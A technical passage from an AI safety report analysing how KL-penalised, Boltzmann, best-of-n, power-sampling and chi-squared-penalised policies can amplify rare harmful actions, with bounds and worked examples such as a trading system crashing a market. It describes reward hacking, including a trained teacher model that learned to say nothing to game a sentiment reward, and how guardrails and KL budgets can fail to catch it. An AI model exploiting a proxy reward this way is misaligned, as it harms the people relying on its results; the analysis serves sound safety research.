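Developers usually monitor KL divergence during training, so it helps to know how it depends on β. Let Λ(β) = ln Z(β). Differentiating once gives the policy's average utility, Λ′ = E_π[U], and differentiating again gives the variance of utility under the policy, Λ″ = Var_π(U). The logarithm of the density ratio is βU − Λ, so its average under the policy is

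KL = βΛ′ − Λ

Differentiating this, the two Λ′ terms cancel and leave

dKL/dβ = β Var_π(U)

Near β = 0, the variance of U under the policy is close to its variance under the base distribution γ, so KL ≈ β² Var_γ(U)/2. Doubling a small β therefore roughly quadruples the divergence. If U is Gaussian under γ with variance σ², its variance is the same at every β, so KL = β²σ²/2 exactly.

If the score is Gaussian under the base policy with variance σ², the Boltzmann policy raises the average score by βσ², which equals √(2σ² KL). Mroueh proves that no policy, however it is trained, can gain more than √(2σ² KL) for a given KL divergence if the score's tails under the base policy are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Doubling the gain of a policy already at this limit therefore takes at least four times the KL divergence.

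The small-β formula fails once the policy starts to give unusual actions substantial probability. In the three-action example, the base variance is 0.118, so the formula predicts a divergence of 0.31 nats at β = ln 10. The actual divergence is 1.355 nats, because reweighting has raised the variance to 0.677 by that point.

As β grows, KL levels off only if the best actions have positive probability under the base distribution. If their combined probability is m, the policy approaches sampling only from them, and KL approaches ln(1/m). In the three-action example this limit is ln 100, or 4.605 nats. If the best actions have zero probability, KL keeps growing. For the power-law family it grows like s ln β, because the variance shrinks like s/β².

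The divergence and the largest density ratio are related by

KL = ln(1/q_eff) − β(U_max − E_π[U])

The last term is β times the policy's average shortfall from the top score. For a power-law score, it approaches s nats as β grows. When the score is the average of ten marks and β = 100, the KL divergence is about 13 nats, but the largest ratio is 10^10, whose natural logarithm is about 23. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has a ratio of only about 440,000 for every action it takes.

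### An isolated peak

The range-only limit at the start becomes exact in one simple case. Suppose that a single harmful action has a base probability of m = 10^−6 and scores Δ above all the others, which tie. Its odds under the Boltzmann policy are its base odds multiplied by exp(βΔ):

π(harm)/(1 − π(harm)) = (m/(1 − m)) exp(βΔ)

| βΔ | Probability of the harmful action | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
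| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 4.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 |
| 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 |
| 9.2 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 13.8 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 18.4 | 99% | 13.6 |

Doubling β so that βΔ rises from 9.2 to 18.4 raises the probability of the harmful action from 1% to 99%. At 1%, the measurements a developer would normally watch have barely changed. The KL divergence is less than 0.1 nats, and the average score has risen by only 0.01Δ.

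Testing at a mild setting gives little warning for the same reason. At βΔ = 4.6, a thousand test runs have a 90% chance of containing no harmful action, but tripling β raises the action's probability to 50%. While the probability is small, equal increases in β multiply it by the same factor, so it looks flat at first. The same increase in β that takes it from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 then takes it from 1 in 10,000 to 1%.

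A quantilizer with q = exp(−βΔ) would raise the probability by the same factor. Its largest multiplier is 1/q, so its owner knows that limit as soon as they choose q. An owner who sets β = 10 must also find Δ to know the multiplier, and Δ depends on an action that ordinary sampling almost never produces.

That gap in knowledge also makes q_eff hard to measure. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 actions from the base and uses the highest observed score as U_max. There is a 99% chance that the sample misses the harmful action. All the observed scores are then equal, so the estimated fraction is 1 and the policy looks as safe as imitation. The true fraction at βΔ = 9.2 is about 0.0001. If the score has a hard ceiling, such as from clipping it at 1, the developer can fix the estimate by using the ceiling as U_max. Missing a rare peak then makes the estimated fraction too small, which errs on the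 side of caution.

Now suppose the other actions' scores are uniform between 0 and 1 instead of tied, and the harmful action scores 1.1. The odds of the harmful action are then about 10^−6 × β exp(0.1β), so its probability is 1% at β = 53, 50% at β = 93 and 99% at β = 135. As β rises, most of the legitimate improvement comes before nearly all of the danger. At β = 20, the ordinary actions that the policy takes already average 0.95, and the harmful action has a probability of about 1 in 7,000. Raising β to 93 increases that average only to 0.989.

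### Samplers that draw in proportion to a reward

Some generators aim to sample objects in proportion to their reward, which keeps the results varied. The main example is the generative flow network (GFlowNet), which builds an object, such as a molecule, step by step. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou et al., 2021) describes training objectives that make the probability of each finished object approximately proportional to its reward R.

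Since R = exp(ln R), such a sampler is a Boltzmann policy with U = ln R, β = 1, and a base that gives every object the same probability. Users who want higher rewards train the network on R^β instead. *QGFN* (2024) describes this exponent as a common way to make samples greedier. If one molecule has twice the reward of another, the network should produce it twice as often at β = 1 and about a million times as often at β = 20.

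The effective quantile fraction for these samplers is the average of (R/R_max)^β over all objects. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, this is 1/(β + 1), or one half at β = 1 and 1/21 at β = 20. The resulting limit on harm is useful only if harm is rare among all the objects the network could build. A uniform distribution over possible molecules isn't based on what people have done, so designers have less reason to trust it than to trust a model of what chemists make.

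In some experiments, though not all, raising the exponent β increases reward and reduces variety, as expected. QGFN reports that a higher exponent often causes numerical instability and reduces diversity, and can lead to mode collapse, where the network produces only a few kinds of object. In the RNA design tasks of *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* (2026), β = 1 performed clearly worse than larger exponents. On the harder task, β = 20 achieved a higher average reward than β = 10 but was unstable, and β = 10 did best overall. *Pretraining Generative Flow Networks with Inexpensive Rewards for Molecular Graph Generation* (2025) describes a similar risk for molecules, where a high exponent makes the network exploit the good regions it finds early and miss others.

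By contrast, *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes* (2023) generated 5,000 molecules for each combination of reward and exponent and found that the number of clearly distinct molecules above a score threshold rose with the exponent. For two of the rewards, it found no loss of diversity. This is compatible with the formulas, because sharpening removes variety to the extent that scores differ. If many unlike molecules score nearly as well as the best one, a large β still leaves the policy spread over all of them. Some of the collapse seen elsewhere may also come from training that fails to find every peak.

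### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes the Scientist AI, a system designed to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions without pursuing goals. The paper suggests that GFlowNets could help the system sample explanations in proportion to their posterior probability and propose experiments, with higher probability for more informative ones. It contrasts reward maximization, which may settle on any single high-reward policy, with reward matching, which looks for all the ways to get a high reward.

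In its discussion of extra computation at run time, the proposal also notes that changing a GFlowNet's "temperature" can turn it into an approximate optimizer. It acknowledges that if users ask the system for action plans, sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization. Its remedies include hypothetical questions that assume the answer has no influence on the world, and a guardrail that rejects an action when the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold.

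Suppose that, in the isolated-peak example, a guardrail randomly blocks 99 of every 100 attempts at the harmful action and never blocks anything else. The odds of harm fall by a factor of 100, so even odds now require βΔ = 18.4 instead of 13.8. If the guardrail consistently misses this action, the odds don't change. A sharpened sampler makes this second case more worrying because it repeatedly chooses the same few plans.

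*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a later formal argument for the design's question-answering component. It argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but its result does not cover the safety of agentic systems built on top of the predictor. A program that asked the predictor about many plans and then used an exponent to favour the highest-rated ones would be such a system, and would need its own limit on concentration.

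### Power sampling from language models

Sharpening with an exponent is also used to improve language models without a reward. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample whole responses from the power distribution, proportional to γ(a)^α with α > 1. They report reasoning results close to those of reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, derive the power distribution as the optimum of a KL-regularized objective whose reward is the response's own log-probability. In this report's notation, U = ln γ and β = α − 1.

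With this score, most rare responses become rarer, except those that are still more probable than any single ordinary response. Suppose a model gives each of a billion differently worded ordinary answers a probability of about one in a billion, and gives one fixed harmful response a probability of one in a million, a thousand times that of any other response. The harmful response's probability is then about 3 in 100,000 at α = 1.5, 1 in 1,000 at α = 2, 50% at α = 3 and 99.9% at α = 4.

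Talwar and colleagues observed a harmless version of this when they trained models to match the power distribution closely, raising α in stages from 1.5 to 4. Short responses tend to have a higher total probability than long ones because they involve fewer uncertain choices. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, collapsed into overly short answers during training. The chat-tuned version did not, which they attribute to chat tuning giving it a strong prior over response length. The chat-tuned version solved 78.4% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition mathematics questions, compared with 73.1% under ordinary sampling.

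One of their measures was how often at least one of k attempts was correct, which rewards variety as well as accuracy. With mild sharpening (α = 1.5), the chat model scored higher than with no sharpening when k was large, but its score fell as α increased further. A developer who tested only the mild setting would have had no sign of the later decline.

The formulas for an exact power distribution may not describe the samplers people use. Exact sampling would require a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du therefore start with one response, repeatedly regenerate part of it, and accept or reject each change according to its likelihood. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many candidate responses in parallel and gives more weight to those that fit the target. Talwar and colleagues found that neither method reaches the power distribution at realistic computing budgets. In one run of the parallel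 method with α = 4, the weights of 64 candidates became so uneven within 64 tokens that the set was equivalent to only about eight equally weighted candidates.

They conclude that these samplers mostly search for likely responses and keep the best ones. On the chat model, simple best-of-n, ranked by average log-probability per token, scored 77.0%, and the parallel method scored 76.9%. The best-of-n limit of n times the base cost doesn't transfer directly, because their best-of-n baseline draws its candidates at a low temperature, which sharpens each word choice before the selection begins. The limit is therefore n times the cost of low-temperature sampling, which may be higher than the base cost.

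Low-temperature sampling isn't a low-compute substitute for the power distribution either. Karan and Du prove that the two differ, because low-temperature sampling sharpens each token's distribution separately, while the power distribution sharpens the distribution over whole responses. Adapting their example, suppose a first token "a" leads to one response with probability 0.44, and "b" leads to two responses with probability 0.28 each. With α = 2, the power distribution weights "a" by 0.44² and "b" by 0.28² + 0.28², so "a" has a 55% probability. Low-temperature sampling weights "a" by 0.44² and "b" by 0.56², so "b" has a 62% probability. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) expresses the difference as a correction factor for each token, which depends on all the ways the response could continue.

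Training can also build the sharpening into the model. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a search over sixteen candidates added 12.4 points to the untrained model's results, and a model trained to imitate the power distribution gained 11.6 points with a single response. Running the search on the trained model added only 1.6 points more. If developers then use the trained model as the base for the full power distribution, the exponents multiply, so two rounds at α = 2 amount to α = 4 relative to the original model. In the billion-wordings example, the harmful response would have a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the first round and 99.9% after the second.

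## What a KL budget guarantees about a rare disaster

Developers who train with a KL penalty can estimate how far the policy has moved from the base distribution. They seldom know the gaps between scores that determine where a Boltzmann policy puts its probability, so the KL budget K is often the only number they could use to bound harm. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give the usual reason for trusting it, that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy stay very unlikely. This holds if the budget is small enough. To protect against a one-in-a-million crash as well as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does, the budget must be below a thousandth of a nat.

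### Disaster or no disaster

Let p be the probability of the disaster under the base distribution γ, and r its probability under the policy π. Sort the actions into those that cause the disaster and those that don't. The KL divergence then splits exactly into three terms:

KL(π‖γ) = d(r‖p) + r × KL_in + (1 − r) × KL_out

d(r‖p) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

KL_in measures how differently π and γ divide their probability among the disastrous actions, and KL_out does the same for the harmless ones. Neither can be negative, so any policy within the budget satisfies d(r‖p) ≤ K. This is a special case of the data-processing inequality, which implies that merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence. Mroueh uses the same inequality to study best-of-n.

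The largest r that satisfies the inequality has no simple formula, but a computer finds it at once. Rearranging d gives a rougher limit that fits on one line:

d(r‖p) = r ln(1/p) + (1 − r) ln(1/(1 − p)) − h(r)

Here h(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r) is the entropy of a biased coin, which is never more than ln 2. The middle term is never negative. Dropping it and replacing h(r) with ln 2 leaves

r ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p)

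The next table applies both limits to the market crash, where p = 10^-6 and ln(1/p) = 13.816. The last column shows the most a quantilizer with the same KL divergence could do.

| K (nats) | Any policy within the budget | One-line limit | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.051 | 0.00000101 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.057 | 0.0000011 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.12 | 0.0000027 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.0000074 |
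| 4.605 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.022 |
| 13.816 | 1 | 1 (vacuous) | 1 (vacuous) |

Both kinds of policy can make the crash certain at 13.8 nats, but a KL budget loses most of its protection long before that. The quantilizer's limit on the crash probability is p × exp(K), which stays tiny until the last few nats. The limit for an arbitrary policy rises roughly in proportion to K, and one nat is enough for such a policy to raise the crash probability from one in a million to nearly one in ten.

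These bounds can be tight. A policy reaches the exact limit if it multiplies the probability of every disastrous action by one factor and the probability of every harmless action by another, because KL_in and KL_out are then zero. A Boltzmann policy with an isolated harmful peak does this.

An owner who tolerates one crash in 10,000 decisions must keep K at or below d(10^-4‖10^-6), which is 0.00036 nats. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives the same guarantee with a KL divergence of 4.605 nats, nearly 13,000 times as much. Tolerating one crash in 1,000 raises the limit on K to 0.0059 nats.

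Under a KL budget alone, making the base distribution safer helps little. Suppose the firm finds a base that crashes the market once in a trillion decisions instead of once in a million. At 4.605 nats, the quantilizer's limit falls a millionfold, from 10^-4 to 10^-10. The limit for an arbitrary policy with the same KL budget falls only from 38% to 18%, because it depends on the logarithm of the base's crash probability, p.

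Cohen and colleagues ran experiments with budgets large enough for this to matter. A language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score. They note that exp(10) is about 22,000, so a budget of 10 nats can make the trained model always do something the base model does in one conversation out of 22,000. A budget of 20 nats can do the same for something the base model does in one conversation out of 485 million.

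### When harm comes in degrees

Many harms aren't all-or-nothing. Suppose that the unknown cost c runs from 0 to a maximum of C and averages k under the base. The most familiar bound for this case is Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It implies

E_π[c] ≤ k + C√(K/2)

Aminian and colleagues use the same inequality to limit how much reward soft best-of-n can gain. As a limit on harm, it is vacuous by K = 2 for any C. It is already weak at K = 0.01, where it allows a crash probability of 7.1%, although the true maximum is 0.16%.

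Pinsker's inequality gives a loose bound here because total variation doesn't depend on how rare an event was initially. Raising a probability from 40% to 50% counts the same as raising it from one in a million to 10%. Cohen and colleagues prove that this also makes total variation a poor constraint for training. A reward maximizer under such a constraint raises the probability of optimal actions only, even if the base is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. With a limit of 10%, it can move a tenth of its probability to the highest-scoring action, however strange. A KL constraint at least penalizes the same increase more heavily for rarer actions, and it never permits an action that is impossible under the base.

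The Donsker–Varadhan bound keeps this information about rarity. For any positive number λ,

E_π[c] ≤ (K + ln E_γ[exp(λc)])/λ

The proof reuses the argument that showed the Boltzmann policy to be optimal. Let π_λ be a Boltzmann policy whose score is the harm itself, so that its probabilities are proportional to γ(a)exp(λc(a)). Expanding the definition gives

KL(π‖π_λ) = KL(π‖γ) − λE_π[c] + ln E_γ[exp(λc)]

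The left side can't be negative, so rearranging gives the bound. For the market crash, E_γ[exp(λc)] is 1 + p(exp(λ) − 1). Choosing λ = ln(1/p) gives the one-line limit above, and the best choice of λ gives the exact limit.

The same method covers any cost c between 0 and C. An exponential curve lies below the straight line joining two of its points in the interval between them, so exp(λc) is at most 1 + (c/C)(exp(λC) − 1). The limit for a yes-or-no disaster therefore still applies, with k/C in place of p and E_π[c]/C in place of r. The designers need to know only the cost's average under π and its maximum. The limit becomes vacuous at K = ln(C/k), the same divergence at which a quantilizer's limit does.

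If the cost has no maximum, the Donsker–Varadhan bound works as long as E_γ[exp(λc)] is finite for some positive λ. For example, if costs under the base follow an exponential distribution with mean k, a cost above 10k occurs about once in 22,000 decisions. With a KL budget of 4.605 nats, the best λ gives E_π[c] ≤ 7.6k. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could at worst pick from the most costly 1% of actions, which average 5.6k. A KL budget is therefore nearly as good as a quantilizer when harm is common and its extremes are mild. If extreme costs are so frequent that E_γ[exp(λc)] is infinite for every positive λ, the bound provides no limit.

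### The same bound for rewards

Mroueh's limit on reward gain, √(2σ²KL), comes from applying the Donsker–Varadhan bound to the reward instead of the cost. A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if ln E_γ[exp(λ(U − E_γ[U]))] is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ, as it is for a Gaussian. For such a reward, the bound limits the gain to K/λ + λσ²/2, and choosing λ = √(2K)/σ gives σ√(2K). For sub-gamma rewards, whose tails are somewhat heavier, Mroueh adds a term proportional to K.

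The inequality also works in the other direction, so if the true value of an action is sub-Gaussian under the base, its average can't fall by more than σ√(2K), which is about 3.03σ at 4.605 nats. But σ can be larger than the standard deviation. The cost of the market crash is 1 with probability 10^-6 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.001. Using 0.001 as σ would limit the crash probability to 0.3% at 4.605 nats, but an isolated peak can raise it to 38%. The smallest σ that meets the sub-Gaussian definition for this cost is about 0.19, which gives a valid but loose limit of 58%. A developer who estimates σ from the spread of ordinary outcomes would therefore be far too confident about rare ones.

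### Large ratios are cheap when they are rare

A small KL budget can allow a large increase in the probability of a rare disaster because KL divergence takes the logarithm of the density ratio before averaging. Suppose a policy gives the crash a 1% probability, 10,000 times its base rate. The logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, and multiplying it by the 1% probability gives 0.092 nats. Slightly lowering the probability of everything else subtracts 0.01 nats, so the total is about 0.08. A limit on the ratio itself would have to be at least 10,000 to permit the same policy.

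Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare this with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio without taking its logarithm:

χ²(π‖γ) = E_π[π(a)/γ(a)] − 1

The chi-squared divergence is the coverage of the policy minus one. An action's contribution to the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of its ratio, while its contribution to the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. In the example above, the ratio of 10,000 occurs 1% of the time, so it contributes 100 to the average ratio. The chi-squared divergence is therefore about 100, even though the KL divergence of 0.08 nats makes the policy look almost unchanged.

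A developer can still miss it when estimating the average from samples of the policy. There is a 37% chance that 100 samples contain no crash, and the estimate would then be close to zero.

### Limits between KL and the largest ratio

Between KL divergence and the largest ratio, the Rényi divergences of intermediate order give a series of limits. For order α above 1, the definition is

D_α(π‖γ) = ln(E_γ[(π(a)/γ(a))^α])/(α − 1)

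The probability of the disaster is the average, under γ, of the density ratio multiplied by an indicator that is 1 for disastrous actions and 0 for others. Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product by separate averages of powers of each factor. Here it gives

r ≤ (p × exp(D_α))^((α−1)/α)

At α = 2, exp(D_2) is the coverage, 1 + χ², so the bound is the earlier √(p × coverage). As α goes to infinity, the exponent approaches 1 and the bound becomes p times the largest ratio, which is the quantilizer's bound. As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and the bound approaches 1. This method therefore gives no useful bound for KL divergence, which needs the separate argument about two outcomes.

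Suppose a developer caps D_α at 4.605, or ln 100. The maximum crash probability is then 4.6% if the cap applies at α = 1.5, 1% at α = 2, 0.063% at α = 5 and 0.01% at α = ∞. A higher α makes the same cap stricter because D_α never decreases as α rises. For every order α, a cap of 13.8 or more guarantees nothing about the crash probability.

The order α that gives the lowest bound depends on the policy. For a Boltzmann policy with Gaussian utility, D_α is α times the KL divergence. At a KL divergence of 4.605 nats, the chi-squared bound on the crash probability is 10%, and the lowest bound from any order is 8.5%, at α = 1.73. The exact worst-case probability is 4.3%. Higher orders give weaker bounds here because the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the base distribution's has no maximum.

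For best-of-n, Rényi divergences of higher order α give tighter bounds on the crash probability. Mroueh calculates how large each divergence can be for a given n. With n = 271, the resulting bound is 1.2% at α = 2 and 0.049% at α = 10. As α goes to infinity, the bound approaches n times the base probability, or 0.027%, which is the same bound that the direct argument about n draws gives.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

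Comparing best-of-n with other policies at equal divergence requires its KL divergence, for which researchers long used the formula

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Each possible response can be given a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its score, so that the rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed. The best of n draws then has rank density n × u^(n−1), which is also its density ratio to a single draw. The average of ln u under that density is −1/n, so the KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio ln n + (n − 1) ln u, is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

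*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that this formula is an upper bound that can exceed the true value. The formula's derivation treats ranks as continuous, which is accurate only if the n draws are unlikely to include the same response twice. If no response has a base probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 271, this bound guarantees an error under 0.015 nats only if δ is about 10^-7 or lower.

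The formula for best-of-n's KL divergence fails in a simple case. If the base model produces two responses with equal probability, best-of-n can at most choose the better one every time, so its KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n.

The error can be much larger when only a rare action scores above the rest. Suppose the crash has the highest score and all other actions tie, with ties broken at random. At n = 271, the formula gives 4.606 nats, but the true divergence is only 0.0012. The crash probability is about 0.00027 whether or not the other actions tie, so the danger can be judged from n but not from the true KL divergence.

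### Five policies at 4.605 nats

The next table compares five policies with the same KL divergence from the base, except for a difference caused by rounding n to a whole number. In the best-of-n row, ranks are continuous, so the formula is exact. In the worst case, the crash is in the top-scoring millionth of the base distribution.

| Policy | Setting | Largest density ratio | Coverage (1 + χ²) | Worst crash probability |
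|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Best-of-n | n = 271 | 271 | 136 | 0.00027 |
| Boltzmann, uniform utility | β ≈ 272 | 272 | 136 | 0.00027 |
| Boltzmann, Gaussian utility | βσ ≈ 3.03 | no maximum | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| Boltzmann, isolated peak | βΔ ≈ 13.3 | 381,000 | 146,000 | 0.38 |

The Gaussian row shows how the calculation works:

1. The KL divergence of this policy is β²σ²/2. Setting it to 4.605 gives βσ = √9.210 = 3.035.
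2. The top millionth of a Gaussian starts 4.753 standard deviations above its mean.
3. The policy shifts the mean up by 3.035 standard deviations, so that cut-off is now only 4.753 − 3.035 = 1.718 above the new mean.
4. A Gaussian exceeds its mean by 1.718 standard deviations with probability 0.043.

For the isolated peak, substituting r = 0.381 into d(r‖p) gives 0.381 × 12.851 − 0.619 × 0.480 = 4.60 nats. No policy with this divergence can have a disaster probability above 0.381.

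The crash probabilities in the last column differ by a factor of 3,800, and the KL divergence doesn't reflect this. The probabilities differ even among the three Boltzmann policies, so the type of policy doesn't determine them either. With uniform utility, many actions score nearly as well as the best one and share the extra probability, whereas with an isolated peak, one action gets all of it.

The quantilizer's value in the column of largest ratios is the lowest possible for a policy 4.605 nats from its base. KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so it can't exceed the log of the largest ratio. Any such policy must therefore take some action at least about 100 times as often as the base does.

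For the same KL divergence, the Boltzmann policy raises the average score more than the quantilizer does. With Gaussian utility, it raises the score by 3.03σ, compared with 2.67σ for the quantilizer with q = 0.01. The quantilizer can match the higher score if q is reduced to about 0.00315, which raises its KL divergence to 5.76 nats and its maximum crash probability to 1 in 3,150. The Boltzmann policy with the same average score could crash the market once in 23 decisions. A developer who chose between these two policies by lower KL divergence would therefore choose the more dangerous one.

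### Penalizing chi-squared divergence

Two research groups proposed in 2024 that developers penalize chi-squared divergence in place of KL or in addition to it. To see what changes, let the system maximize

E_π[U] − χ²(π‖γ)/(2β)

The best policy now has density ratios that rise in a straight line with utility:

π(a)/γ(a) = max(0, 1 + β(U(a) − ν))

The constant ν makes the probabilities add up to 1, and actions for which the expression is negative get zero probability. If the scores lie in a range of width R, ν must be at least the lowest score, because otherwise every ratio would exceed 1 and the probabilities would add up to more than 1. So no ratio can exceed 1 + βR. Under a KL penalty, the corresponding limit is exp(βR).

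For scores between 0 and 1, the chi-squared bound limits the crash probability to about 1 in 68,000 at β = 13.8, where the KL bound is already too weak to rule out any crash probability.

The same β allows different amounts of optimization under the two penalties, so comparing policies with equal average utility is fairer. If utility is uniformly distributed, the largest ratio needed to average 0.995 is 100 for a quantilizer, 133 under the chi-squared penalty and 200 for a Boltzmann policy. The differences are modest because there is no isolated peak to exploit.

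The chi-squared and KL penalties give very different results when one harmful action scores far above all the others. Under the chi-squared penalty, an action with base probability m that scores Δ above the rest has a probability of about m(1 + βΔ). If m is one in a million, the action reaches 1% only when βΔ is about 10,000, and doubling β then raises it to 2%. Under a KL penalty, which produces a Boltzmann policy, doubling β raises the action's probability from 1% to 99%. Tests at a low β are therefore much more informative about higher settings under the chi-squared penalty.

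Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build a training method on this idea. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without fitting a separate reward model. DPO relies on a formula that recovers an action's reward from the logarithm of its density ratio. A pure chi-squared penalty breaks that formula, because it can set probabilities to zero and so erase the reward of those actions. Their method, χPO, uses both penalties at once, and the logarithm in DPO's formula becomes the ratio plus its logarithm. This is a one-line change to the code. Up to constant factors, the largest ratio still grows no faster than 1 + βR, with β again as the inverse temperature. (Their paper uses β for the penalty coefficient and includes a factor of one half in the definition of chi-squared.)

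Their main theorem is about learning from limited data. Given n preference pairs, χPO's true average reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most a constant times

√(coverage of the comparison policy × ln(number of candidate policies)/n)

χPO performs nearly as well as any policy whose responses the base produces often enough for the data to cover, but the guarantees for methods like DPO depend on how well the data covers the worst candidate policy. The theorem for χPO assumes that the candidates include the ideal policy under the combined penalty, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The constant in its bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

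One of their examples shows the difference. With n = 1,000 pairs, the base gives a safe response worth 0.5 half the time. Two rare responses have a probability of 1 in 2,000 each, and one of them is worth 1 and the other 0. All remaining responses are worth 0. In about 14% of datasets neither rare response appears, so nothing in the data indicates which one is good. Suppose that the learner guesses wrong and gives the worthless one a score of 1:

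- At β = 13.8, a Boltzmann policy picks the worthless rare response about half the time, so its true average reward is 0.25.
- At β = 6.9, which is the Boltzmann policy's best setting here, it still picks worthless responses 6% of the time.
- At β = 13.8 under the pure chi-squared penalty, the policy picks the worthless rare response 0.4% of the time and the safe one otherwise. Its average reward is 0.498.

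Huang and colleagues prove that no β lets DPO match χPO's rate of improvement with n in constructions of this kind.

The theorem is about average reward, so it doesn't directly limit rare disasters. If a crash lowers the reward by 1, a policy whose average reward falls short by only 0.001 could still crash the market once in a thousand decisions. Protection against the crash itself comes from the cap on the density ratio.

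### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues reach the same penalty from a different assumption. They suppose that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ, above zero, under the base policy. They then prove that

true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base. The proof treats the proxy as a multiple of the true reward plus an uncorrelated error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy can shift the average of that error by at most √χ² standard deviations.

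For a Boltzmann policy with Gaussian utility and ρ = 0.9, the guaranteed true gain peaks at 0.48 standard deviations when the KL divergence is 0.57 nats, and falls to zero at about 1.4 nats. At 4.605 nats, the theorem allows a loss of 45 standard deviations, while a quantilizer could lose at most 1.9. So even with a good proxy, neither policy is guaranteed any improvement at 4.605 nats.

Their experiments compared the penalties in five environments, using the best penalty strength found for each. In the language-model test, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The median true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The standard deviation across training runs was 0.27 with the KL penalty and 0.07 with chi-squared, so the gap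 between the two medians was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

The gap was larger in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. Average reward there was 9.17 against 6.86 when the penalties applied to how often the policy visited each combination of state and action. But in a pandemic simulation, the best result came from a KL penalty on how often the policy visited each state. These tests measured only average reward, so they can't show how either penalty affects an event with a base probability of one in a million.

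Aminian and colleagues describe a later proposal that applies chi-squared regularization to best-of-n.

Sriraman and Block's objection to strict caps on density ratios also applies to chi-squared penalties on language models. A chi-squared penalty grows just as steeply when the model makes a good long response much more likely as when it makes a rare disaster much more likely.

Switching to another divergence also can't give a useful bound for a policy that has already moved far from its base. Coverage is always at least exp(KL), so a policy with a KL divergence of 20 nats has a coverage of at least 485 million. For a one-in-a-million disaster, every bound in the Rényi family is vacuous once the KL divergence reaches 13.8 nats.

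## Heavy tails and the failure of small KL budgets

If a market crash can cost at most 1, a small enough KL budget keeps its expected cost low. Other harms, such as a trader's hidden losses, have no obvious maximum. If these losses can be arbitrarily large and the largest ones aren't rare enough, no KL budget above zero limits their expected cost.

Two hidden costs, each averaging 2 under the base distribution, illustrate what "rare enough" means. The first is exponential and exceeds x with probability exp(−x/2). The second is Pareto and exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x above 1. A cost above 100 has probability of about 2 × 10^-22 in the first case and 1 in 10,000 in the second.

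Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail probability eventually exceeds exp(−ax) for every positive a. Under this definition, the Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed, while the exponential and the Gaussian are light-tailed.

### A large cost at almost no divergence

Their Theorem 1 concerns any heavy-tailed quantity with a finite average. For a hidden cost, the proof builds a dangerous policy as follows:

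1. Choose a high threshold t and a constant b. Raise the total probability of actions that cost more than t to b/t, multiplying each by the same factor, and scale down all other actions to compensate.
2. The raised actions cost more than t on average, so they add at least (b/t) × t = b to the expected cost.
3. If F(t) is the base probability of a cost above t, the KL divergence is at most (b/t) ln(1/F(t)).
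4. For a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t grows.

(The paper calls the constant c, which here stands for the cost.)

In the Pareto case, F(t) is 1/t² and the average cost above t is 2t, so the expected cost rises by about 2b. The next table uses b = 5.

| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | Density ratio above t | Expected cost | KL divergence (nats) |
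|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-4 | 0.05 | 500 | 11.9 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 10^-6 | 0.005 | 5,000 | 12.0 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 10^-8 | 0.0005 | 50,000 | 12.0 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^-12 | 0.000005 | 5,000,000 | 12.0 | 0.000072 |

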